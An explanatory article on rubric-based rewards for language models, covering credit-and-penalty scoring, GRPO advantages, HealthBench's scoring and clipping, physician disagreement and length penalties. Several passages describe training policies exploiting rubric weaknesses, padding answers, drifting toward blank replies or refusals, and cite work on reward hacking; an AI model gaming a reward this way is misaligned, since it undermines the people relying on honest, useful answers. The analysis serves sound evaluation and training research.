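# Rubric rewards that add points for good content and subtract points for errors

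## What is a rubric reward, and why combine credit with penalties?

A rubric reward is a numerical score for a language model's answer, calculated from a list of criteria written specifically for the question. Some criteria add points for content the answer should include, while others subtract points for errors or other unwanted content. Developers use these scores to compare models and, since 2025, to train them, mainly in fields like medicine and science, where an answer key isn't enough to judge a long free-text answer.

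The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes attempts, receives a number for each and shifts towards whatever earned the higher numbers. The text that the model has to respond to is the *prompt*. The model in training is the *policy*, and the number it receives for an answer is the *reward*. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can supply the reward by checking the result. For a worried question about a rash, no such program exists, and a rubric fills the gap. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual set-up. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each with a *weight*, the number of points it carries. A second language model, the *judge*, reads the answer and returns yes or no for each criterion. With $g_k = 1$ for yes and $g_k = 0$ for no, the raw score is

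$$S = \sum_k w_k\, g_k$$

where $w_k$ is above zero for a positive criterion and below zero for a negative one. Published systems then rescale this sum in various ways.

The score still has to become a push on the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues do this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as do Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (Gunjal and colleagues used 16), the judge scores them all, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of its group:

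$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's *advantage*. The update makes an answer more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need a second network.

If all 16 answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The formula would also divide by zero, so *OR Else* (2026) gives a version that sets a small minimum for the denominator. Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division inflates advantages on prompts where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong, so some training recipes only subtract the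 mean. With either method, adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the advantages unchanged, because only differences within the group count.

### Why neither half works alone

Suppose an adult writes: "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more now?" A made-up rubric for this prompt might run:

- +5: tells the person to wait at least four hours after the first dose
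- +3: gives the limit of eight such tablets in 24 hours
- +2: names a warning sign that calls for urgent care, such as a sudden, severe headache
- −6: claims that anyone who has taken too much will feel ill at once (in fact liver damage can begin without early symptoms)
- −2: includes material with no bearing on the question

Consider three answers, the first of which is blank. The second is concise: "No, wait until four hours after the first dose, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." The third is padded. It covers all three required points, but adds two paragraphs on the drug's history and includes the false claim about overdose. The table gives each answer's score and, in brackets, its GRPO advantage if these three answers are the whole group.

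| Answer | Credit only | Deduction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 (−1.39) | 0 (+0.71) | 0 (−0.98) |
| Concise | 8 (+0.46) | 0 (+0.71) | 8 (+1.37) |
| Padded, with the error | 10 (+0.93) | −8 (−1.41) | 2 (−0.39) |

With credit only, the padded answer scores highest because its dangerous sentence is not penalized, and training pushes towards it twice as hard as towards the concise one. With deductions only, a blank page gets a perfect score, tied with the concise answer. Since a blank page is much easier to produce reliably than a correct reply, the policy would probably drift towards blank replies. Only the combined score puts the concise answer first and pushes the other two down.

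The last column depends on the weights. Raising the penalty for the false claim from 6 to 9 drops the padded answer to −1, below the blank page. A physician might be happy with that here, but on a hard question, where most honest attempts contain some error, penalties this large would teach the policy to refuse. If a correct statement earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $c$, then a statement that is correct with probability $p$ adds $p - (1-p)c$ points on average, which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. The choice of penalty therefore determines how confident the model should be before it makes a statement. A penalty of 1 requires more than 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 requires more than 75%.

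Both failures turn up in real training runs. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model for the share of its factual claims that a checker could confirm. This ratio has the same weakness as a deduction, because one correct fact earns the same full marks as fifty and is far easier to produce. The model learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail caused the opposite problem. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward combines the share of correct claims, the logarithm of their number, and a bonus when a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. It cut the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the number of correct facts rose by 23%. The reward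 used no prompt-specific rubric, so the result supports rewarding both accuracy and detail in general, not any particular rubric.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rubric rewards that measure only how much of the required content an answer covers. Models trained on these rewards gave more complete answers, but the answers were also longer and contained more unnecessary or false material. Evaluators preferred the answers the same models gave before this training.

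### What a criterion checks, and which way its points run

Mahmoud and colleagues sort criteria by what the judge has to look for. A *presence-based* criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer, or a heading. An *absence-based* criterion concerns errors and unwanted content, so the judge has to verify that a statement is true or that something is absent. This distinction doesn't depend on the sign of the weight. In the rubrics they used for training, all weights are positive, even those on absence-based criteria.

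That is possible because there are two ways to write a penalty. A *negative criterion* describes the error and subtracts points if the judge answers "yes", as in "claims that an overdose makes people ill at once, −6". An *avoidance criterion* describes the error's absence and adds points if the judge answers "yes", as in "avoids claiming that an overdose makes people ill at once, +6". Gunjal and colleagues use avoidance criteria for what they call pitfalls, and give the example "The response avoids misinformation".

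Rewording both penalties in the paracetamol rubric this way gives the blank answer 8 points, the concise one 16 and the padded one 10. On a benchmark, it would look odd for a blank answer to earn 8 of 18 possible points. Within a GRPO group it makes no difference, because every answer gains the same 8 points and subtracting the mean removes them. The two wordings are equivalent only if the judge treats them alike and no later step clips or rescales the scores unevenly.

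Neither wording helps with an error that nobody thought to list. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that required content is fairly easy to list, but no list covers all the ways an answer can go wrong, such as by being misleading, bloated, off topic, overconfident or subtly false. The −6 criterion above penalizes one false claim about overdoses, but an answer would lose no points for a false claim about mixing paracetamol with alcohol.

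### Earlier schemes

Someone who knows nothing can expect half marks on a true-false test by guessing, so in 1920 McCall proposed subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Holzinger's 1924 version extends this to questions with $n$ options by deducting $1/(n-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing earns zero on average. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 scoring methods in the literature, none of which deducts points for a blank answer. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* describes how medical schools in several countries print a penalty-free "question mark" option on their progress tests. Kanzow and colleagues advise against penalties. They argue that the correction treats each wrong answer as a blind guess, although most candidates know something, and that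 it makes the score depend partly on a candidate's willingness to take risks. They also note that penalties leave the ranking unchanged when everybody answers every question. This last point applies much less to free text, where a model chooses how many claims to make. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites India's JEE and the older American SAT as precedents, and proposes that evaluations of language models state in the prompt how confident a model should be before it answers.

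Translation assessors have used scoring systems based only on penalties. Two European Union projects developed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors, between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it and had professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment of text. A major error adds 5 penalty points, a minor one 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25, so 0 is a perfect score and 25 the worst possible. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The method changed the results considerably, with one human translation into German rising from last of ten in the original ratings to third, behind only the two other human translations. Penalties are enough here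 because the source text determines what the translation must contain, so omissions count as errors and a blank page would be penalised. A user's question comes with no such source text, so a rubric needs positive criteria to specify what the answer should contain.

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees) describes a 2003 pilot evaluation of question-answering systems on questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" Assessors listed the relevant facts, or "nuggets", and marked some as vital. A system earned credit for the share of vital nuggets in its response. This could not be the whole score, because a system that returned the entire document collection would always get full marks. Measuring what share of a response's claims belonged there would have required counting them all, which assessors found unworkable, so Voorhees penalized length instead. Each nugget found, vital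 or not, added 100 characters to the response's allowance, and a response that exceeded its allowance lost precision in proportion to the excess. The final score weighted coverage five times as heavily as brevity, a figure Voorhees called arbitrary. When brevity counted for more, one terse system rose from fourth place to first.

Later work changed how credit is assigned. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) replaced the vital label with grades of importance pooled from several assessors, as *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) recounts. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used language models both to write the nuggets and to check answers for them. The automatic scores agreed strongly with human assessors' scores for ranking whole systems, but less well on individual questions. Their method measures only coverage and doesn't penalize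 extra text, though the competition they studied capped answers at 400 words.

In 2025 the format moved from evaluation into training. HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, had put credit and penalties into a single list for each conversation, and Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics of this general kind as the reward in GRPO. Cheap automatic judges made that feasible. Voorhees's assessors read 200 responses, from eight system runs on 25 questions, whereas one pass through Gunjal and colleagues' roughly 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 answers each, requires about 320,000 gradings. A badly written rubric can misrank a system in an evaluation, but in training it teaches the policy to produce whatever the rubric gives too much credit for.

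## How does HealthBench turn physicians' points into a score?

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well language models handle conversations about health. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer from a patient, clinician or other user. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points and never zero. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark.

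Physicians wrote each of these criteria for one particular conversation, except for 34 *consensus criteria*, which recur across many conversations and cover general conduct, such as referring an emergency early and clearly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count only 30 distinct wordings among these 34. According to Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, OpenAI assigned each conversation to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or responding under uncertainty, and each criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A subset called HealthBench Hard holds 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly.

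### From verdicts to a number

OpenAI's set-up uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a separate call for each criterion in the rubric. Each call contains the conversation, the answer and the criterion, and the judge returns a short explanation with a verdict of true or false.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the judge's prompt in full. An answer has to meet every part of a criterion, but it doesn't have to include the examples listed after words like "such as". If a criterion calls for mentioning side effects of iron tablets "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", an answer that mentions only cramps still passes. For a negative criterion, the judge has to report whether the undesirable thing happened. Given the criterion "Is overly verbose" and a concise answer, the correct verdict is false, and the answer loses nothing. If the judge instead marked the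 criterion true because the answer was good, the answer would lose points.

The scoring code then divides the raw score, the signed sum of the points for every criterion met, by the total of the positive points alone. For conversation $i$:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k w_{ik}\, g_{ik}}{\sum_{k:\, w_{ik}>0} w_{ik}}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores exactly 1. Penalties reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a score can fall below zero, and how far depends on the rubric. A 10-point penalty lowers the score by 0.40 in a conversation with 25 positive points available, but by only 0.10 in one with 100. HealthBench then averages $s_i$ over all conversations, weighting each equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

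Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce four criteria from a conversation in HealthBench Hard. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a large joint bleed, and that blood pressure is still dropping after factor replacement, meaning an infusion of the missing clotting protein. The criteria are:

- +10: tells the clinician to call for help (an emergency number, intensive care staff or a rapid response team) within the first one or two sentences
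- −10: fails to direct the clinician to call for emergency help
- +7: mentions fluid resuscitation
- +8: recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose

The positive points add up to 25. Ravichandran and colleagues tested DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by their employer, Synduct, on this case. DR. INFO recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no dose and didn't say to call anyone. It earned 7 points and lost 10, so its score is −3/25, or −0.12. The table shows scores for some made-up alternatives, calculated the same way.

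| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −10 | −0.40 |
| DR. INFO's answer | 7 − 10 = −3 | −0.12 |
| The same, plus an exact dose | 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 | 0.20 |
| DR. INFO's answer, with a call for help at the end | 7 | 0.28 |
| "Call the rapid response team now" and nothing else | 10 | 0.40 |
| DR. INFO's answer, opening with a call for help | 10 + 7 = 17 | 0.68 |
| Opening call, fluids and exact dose | 25 | 1.00 |

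Leaving out one sentence at the start lowers the score here by 20 points out of 25, or 0.80, because the response misses the +10 and also receives the −10. The physician who wrote the rubric presumably intended this, since the patient may die while the clinician reads about dosing. But the effect is hard to see from the list of criteria, where no weight exceeds 10.

The blank answer scored zero on the paracetamol rubric, but it scores below zero here because the negative criterion describes an omission, and a blank answer makes that omission. A rubric with a few criteria like this penalizes refusals without needing a special rule against them.

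In the third row, the answer still omits the advice to call for help, but including an exact dose raises its score from −0.12 to 0.20. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory because good content can make up for an omission in this way, and contrasts it with its own rule, which requires an answer to meet a coverage threshold.

### Does the clipping apply to each answer or only to the average?

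HealthBench reports scores between 0 and 1, so the code has to clip negative values, but published accounts differ on the step at which it does this. Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode that clips every answer's score to this range. Shi and colleagues give a formula that clips only the final average, and note that a single conversation can score below zero.

The second version is almost certainly right. Flathers and colleagues repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-4.1 on all 1,000 hard conversations, using OpenAI's published scoring code, which clips the average. They got 0.157, against OpenAI's published 0.16. No answer can score above 1, so clipping each answer could only raise the average. If OpenAI had clipped each answer, the replication should have come out visibly lower, unless hardly any of GPT-4.1's answers scored below zero, which is unlikely with an average of 0.16. *InclusionMed*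 (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, also clips only the final mean for a later version of HealthBench.

Clipping each answer's score at zero, instead of clipping only the average, can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 0.6 on one conversation and −0.4 on another, while model B scores 0.2 on both. Clipping only the average gives A 0.1 and B 0.2. Clipping each answer first turns A's −0.4 into 0, so A averages 0.3 and ranks above B. Clipping each answer also means that further errors don't lower a score that has already reached zero. DR. INFO's answer on the haemophilia case would score zero, the same as a blank answer or a far more dangerous one.

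This makes one published comparison hard to interpret. Ravichandran and colleagues report a score of 0.68 for DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard and compare it with OpenAI's 0.46 for GPT-5. If Synduct's code does what the pseudocode describes, part of that gap comes from the scoring. The size of that part depends on how many of DR. INFO's answers scored below zero.

### How far physicians agree on the verdicts

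The score depends on yes-or-no verdicts, and physicians often disagree about them. Alongside the benchmark, OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts in which 186 physicians judged whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed these verdicts, which cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases. Graders disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

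The physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The disagreement rate among physicians who read the answers was only a little over a third lower than that.

Removing harsh or lenient graders looks unlikely to reduce disagreement much. Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting the worst criteria wouldn't help much either, because differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also compared 26 medical specialties and found no pair that differed reliably. The remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts is specific to the particular case.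 Some of it may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but it's impossible to tell how much because no physician graded the same case twice.

Physicians had separately tagged some conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously. They disagreed on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. I think graders can agree on how to handle an open medical question but fill in missing facts differently. Clearer, more complete conversations should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although these tags explain only about 3% of it.

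The same disagreement limits how closely the judge can be expected to match physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 matches the physicians' verdicts with a macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 means a perfect match on both "met" and "not met". Physicians matched each other at between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. Random disagreements like these largely cancel out in a benchmark average over thousands of conversations, but not in a single score. If the judge flips its verdict on fluid resuscitation, the haemophilia answer's score moves by 0.28.

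### Where the weights come from

The physicians in that dataset gave only verdicts, so it contains no evidence about whether they would agree on the points. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale for ranking one above another, so different conversations may follow different standards. They also object that nothing formally links the criteria to medical evidence, so it is unclear whether clinical guidelines support a "correct" answer.

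Chen and colleagues have a rival benchmark to promote, but their first objection seems fair. In the haemophilia rubric, an exact dose is worth 8 points and fluids are worth 7, and readers have no way to find out why.

The second objection is easier to test and looks weaker. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, reports a check of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later set of 525 queries from clinicians. A language model compared the criteria with clinical guidelines, and people inspected its work. Of the 985 criteria with clinical content, 881 had support in a guideline, 67 concerned something the guideline didn't mention, and 28 contradicted it. For the remaining 9, the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus. Guidelines therefore supported 89% of the clinical criteria, or 86% after allowing for mistakes in the check. The check didn't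 cover the original HealthBench's 5,000 conversations or the number of points each criterion carries.

In *GAPS*, software drafts the rubrics from guidelines and sorts the criteria into tiers. Good content is must-have, should-have or nice-to-have, and errors range from irrelevance to catastrophic harm. The tiers make it easier to explain why one criterion outweighs another, though someone still has to choose a number for each tier. Any catastrophic error sets the whole score to zero, and no score can fall below zero, so an answer with a catastrophic error usually scores the same as a blank one, whereas HealthBench can rank it lower.

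### Three judges and the current scores

Flathers and colleagues later built a mental-health subset of HealthBench. A language model screened the 5,000 conversations, and three licensed clinicians reviewed the candidates. The final set had 610 conversations, 119 of them from HealthBench Hard. Twenty models answered each conversation once, and three judge models from different companies (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) graded every answer. The table shows some of the results.

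| Model | Average of three judges | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Hard conversations, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.598 | 0.689 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.598 | 0.680 | 0.415 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.593 | 0.680 | 0.377 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.672 | 0.408 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.558 | 0.669 | 0.351 |
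| Kimi K3 | 0.568 | 0.534 | 0.652 | 0.310 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.512 | 0.483 | 0.592 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.000 |

The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (Kendall's τ was between 0.926 and 0.947, where 1 means an identical order), but they differed a lot in severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the overall average and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. That gap of 0.12 is about seven times the gap between the first and fifth models, so comparing HealthBench scores from different judges is close to meaningless. Shi and colleagues, for instance, graded with GPT-4 and a shorter prompt, so their scores shouldn't be compared with OpenAI's. Each judge also seemed biased for or against its own company's models, but the effect fell below 0.01 once Flathers and colleagues corrected for severity.

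The top five models are statistically tied. Newer models don't always score higher than older ones. Kimi K3 scored 0.059 below Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 0.000 on the hard conversations is further evidence about clipping. If each answer were clipped separately, practically all 119 answers would have to score zero or less to produce an average that low, whereas if only the mean were clipped, the average before clipping would only have to be negative.

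Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the 610 conversations and Claude Fable 5 refused 3, returning an empty answer each time. Flathers and colleagues graded these like any other answer. One refusal scored −0.340, which fits the haemophilia example, since an empty answer meets criteria that penalize omissions. Another scored +0.147, either because the rubric included a positive criterion that an empty answer can meet, such as avoiding some mistake, or because the judges gave credit in error. Leaving out the refusals raises Claude Opus 5's score from 0.620 to 0.631, which is above Kimi K2.6's, but the difference is within the margin of error.

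By November 2026, the original HealthBench had become less useful for separating strong models. *InclusionMed* ran eight recent models on it, found that their scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100, and left it out of the index but kept HealthBench Professional. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and eight answers per query, the top ten models on the overall index had median scores of 69.1 on patient communication, 48.8 on safety and ethics, and 47.0 on medical calculation. Safety and ethics had the widest range, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that range may reflect missing answers rather than bad ones, because queries that a provider's safety filter kept blocking counted as failures.

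### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional also adjusts for length, since the original formula charges nothing for padding unless a negative criterion happens to cover it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model of that name, gives the adjustment as

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the ordinary score, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$. Every 1,000 characters above 2,000 therefore costs about 2.9 points out of 100. The report also applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, with a larger $c$ of $7.84 \times 10^{-5}$, or 7.8 points per 1,000 characters. The adjustment comes before the averaging, as *InclusionMed* notes.

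On the hard conversations this reverses a ranking. The report gives adjusted scores and approximate average lengths, from which the unadjusted scores follow:

| Model and benchmark | Average length | Adjusted score | Implied unadjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B, Hard | 4,100 | 25.3 | about 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hard | 1,700 | 41.2 | about 39 |
| KMed-31B, Professional | 4,400 | 43.1 | about 50 |
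| GPT-5.6 Sol, Professional | 3,100 | 59.1 | about 62 |

Without the adjustment, KMed-31B is about 3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard. With it, KMed-31B is 16 points behind.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hard set goes up because the formula, as written, adds points to answers under 2,000 characters. It gives a blank answer 5.9 points on Professional and 15.7 on Hard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adapts the method with its own coefficient, $5.75 \times 10^{-5}$, and partly fixes this problem by keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is. Other short answers still gain points, and a good one can score above 1.

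The length penalty is too small to discourage speculative additions. A sentence of 150 characters lowers the score by 0.44 points on Professional. In a rubric like the haemophilia one, meeting a 7-point criterion adds 28 points, so including the sentence raises the expected score if it has at least a 1.6% chance of meeting that criterion. At the higher rate for HealthBench Hard, the break-even chance is 4.2%. The penalty does add up over long stretches of text that meet no criterion.

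Developers have already tuned their systems to the length adjustment. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models. Its developers sorted 525 of its answers by length and found that those under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, because they dropped required content, while those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68. They then told the system to aim for that range. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score improved. At Professional's rate, a cut of that size adds 4.7 points even if the answers meet the same criteria as before.

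## What changes when the score becomes a training reward?

The zero point and range of a benchmark score matter because the score has to be comparable across models and conversations. Much of the scoring formula becomes irrelevant when the score is used as a GRPO reward, which only has to distinguish between several answers to the same prompt. A few details still change what the policy learns, including some that seem minor.

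### Three ways to scale the same points

For a single prompt, let $P$ be the total of the positive weights and $N$ the total size of the negative weights, ignoring their minus signs. An answer earns $p$ points on positive criteria and loses $n$ on negative ones. Papers on rubric training turn these numbers into a reward in three main ways:

$$H = \frac{p-n}{P} \qquad\quad M = \frac{p+N-n}{P+N} \qquad\quad D = \frac{p-n}{P-N}$$

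$H$ is HealthBench's score before clipping, and ranges from $-N/P$ to 1. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses it unclipped as a GRPO reward. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well AI research agents revise reports, uses the same formula for evaluation.

Mahmoud and colleagues give the formula for $M$. It counts every penalty the answer avoids as points earned, so $M$ always lies between 0 and 1. You get the same number if you reword each negative criterion to reward avoiding the error, then divide the points earned by the total weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) flips the judge's verdicts on negative criteria in the same way before scoring.

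$D$, the formula Gunjal and colleagues print, divides by the signed sum of the weights. It is safe only if all the weights are positive, as they were in those training runs. Their appendix shows a medical rubric with 22 positive points and one pitfall worth −1. Under $D$, a perfect answer would score 22/21, or about 1.05. If the penalties are large enough that $N$ equals $P$, the formula divides by zero. If $N$ exceeds $P$, the denominator turns negative and reverses the ranking, so training pushes towards the worst answers.

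### Why H and M train the same model

Since $p - n = P \cdot H$, substituting into $M$ gives

$$M = \frac{P \cdot H + N}{P+N}$$

$P$ and $N$ are fixed for a given prompt, so this is a straight line with slope $P/(P+N)$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant $N/(P+N)$. It then divides by the standard deviation, which removes the slope, so the advantages are identical.

Suppose a rubric has weights +10, +6, +4, −8 and −4, so $P = 20$ and $N = 12$. The policy writes four answers. A careful one earns 16 points and makes no errors. A thorough one earns all 20 but makes the 8-point error. A poor one earns 4 and makes the same error. The fourth is empty.

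| Answer | Earned, lost | $H$ | $M$ | Advantage from $H$ or $M$ | $H$ clipped at 0 | Advantage after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16, 0 | 0.8 | 0.875 | +1.21 | 0.8 | +1.26 |
| Thorough | 20, 8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | +0.73 | 0.6 | +0.70 |
| Poor | 4, 8 | −0.2 | 0.25 | −1.21 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Empty | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.98 |

The mean of $H$ is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.412, so the careful answer's advantage is 0.5/0.412, or 1.21. The mean of $M$ is 0.5625 and its standard deviation is 0.258, so the advantage is 0.3125/0.258, which is also 1.21.

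$D$ gives these advantages too, as long as $P$ is larger than $N$. Raising the smaller penalty from 4 to 16 makes $P - N$ equal to −4, and the four answers then score −4, −3, +1 and 0. Training now pushes the poor answer upwards the most.

Real code differs slightly from this. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation, which changes the careful answer's advantage to 1.2124 under $H$ and 1.2122 under $M$. The gap grows only when a group's scores are almost identical.

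Mahmoud and colleagues used only positive weights, so $N$ was zero and all three formulas were identical. Their results are therefore not evidence for $M$ over $H$. By the algebra, the choice between the two should make no difference as long as GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### Clipping merges the worst answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) both clip $H$ to between 0 and 1 during training. The first studies why rubric training can make medical answers worse, and the second presents a method that revises the rubric as training proceeds.

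In the table, clipping gives the poor answer the same score as the empty one. Training then discourages the answer with a serious error less, and the empty answer more. If every answer in a group scores below zero before clipping, they all end up with the same score and produce no update.

Clipping does have one benefit. Suppose a group consists of three poor answers and an empty one. Without clipping, the empty answer has an advantage of +1.73, so training teaches the policy to stay silent on prompts it can't yet handle. With clipping, all four answers tie and the group provides no training signal. That may be better than teaching the policy not to answer, particularly early in training.

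Ties seem to do only modest harm in the one experiment that offers indirect evidence. A variant in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined the whole medical rubric into a single all-or-nothing item, and in about two thirds of its groups every answer received the same reward. The model trained this way covered slightly less of HealthBench's rubrics than the main version (33.5 against 35.0, with more than a point of variation between runs) and did equally well on the physicians' consensus criteria. However, those ties came from all-or-nothing scoring, whereas clipping creates ties only among the worst answers.

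How often clipping takes effect depends on the data. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used medical rubrics from *RubricHub* (2026), an automatically generated collection. Mahmoud and colleagues' all-positive rubrics came from the same collection, so clipping probably never took effect in that paper's medical run. It probably did when Fan and Yoon trained small models on HealthBench's own rubrics, which contain large penalties.

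Some reward formulas don't work with negative scores. Fan and Yoon multiply the clipped score by a factor between 0.5 and 1 that measures relevance, coherence and concision. Without clipping, if two answers both scored −0.2, a rambling one with a factor of 0.5 would get −0.1 and beat a focused one with a factor of 1. $M$ would avoid this problem without creating ties, but it would give the empty answer a positive score.

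### Scaling credit and penalties separately

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, depart further from $H$. They divide the points earned by $P$ and the points lost by $N$, and only then combine the two. Their "hybrid" reward is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 15\,\frac{p}{P} - 4.5\,\frac{n}{N}\right) + 5 \text{ if the answer is flawless}$$

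This is not a linear function of $H$, because it changes how many points of credit offset one point of penalty. In the worked example, a point of credit adds 15/20, or 0.75, and a point of penalty subtracts 4.5/12, or 0.375. The 8-point error therefore lowers the score as much as missing 4 points of credit. The careful and thorough answers tie at 12, and the poor and empty ones tie at 0.

How much an error lowers the reward also depends on how many other errors the rubric lists. Adding criteria worth another −12 would halve the reward lost to the 8-point error without changing its weight. A rubric writer who adds penalties to make a model safer would therefore weaken the existing ones.

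### When the scale matters again

Training recipes that only subtract the mean leave the slope in the advantage. In the worked example, the careful answer's advantage is 0.5 under $H$ and 0.3125 under $M$.

That ratio varies with the rubric, so no single change in the learning rate can cancel it for every prompt. Suppose two prompts both have $P = 20$, but one has $N = 12$ and the other has $N = 60$. A 10-point difference between two answers becomes a reward difference of 0.5 under $H$ for both prompts. Under $M$ it becomes 0.31 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so prompts with many penalties have less influence on the policy. Under $H$, however, a prompt with a small $P$ can dominate an update, because a 10-point error lowers the reward by 2.0 when $P$ is only 5.

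Fan and Yoon's comparison includes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It beat ordinary GRPO on all four of their medical benchmarks with each of three model families. Dr. GRPO also changes how the update treats answer length, and each configuration had only one training run, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division. Still, it suggests that developers have reason to use recipes that skip this division, and in those recipes the choice between $H$ and $M$ matters.

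The equivalence also fails for answers to different prompts, even with the division. Suppose an answer earns 6 points and loses none on the worked rubric, while an answer to another prompt earns 10 of 20 points on a rubric without penalties. The second answer scores higher under $H$, 0.5 to 0.3, but the first scores higher under $M$, 0.56 to 0.5, because $M$ includes 12 points for errors avoided.

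Ordinary GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, but Fan and Yoon's version also compares answers across two versions of a prompt. They pair each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and adjust the rubric to match. Eight answers to each version then form a single group of 16, with one mean and one standard deviation. If the changed fact adds or removes a penalty, $H$ and $M$ can disagree about which answers to reinforce.

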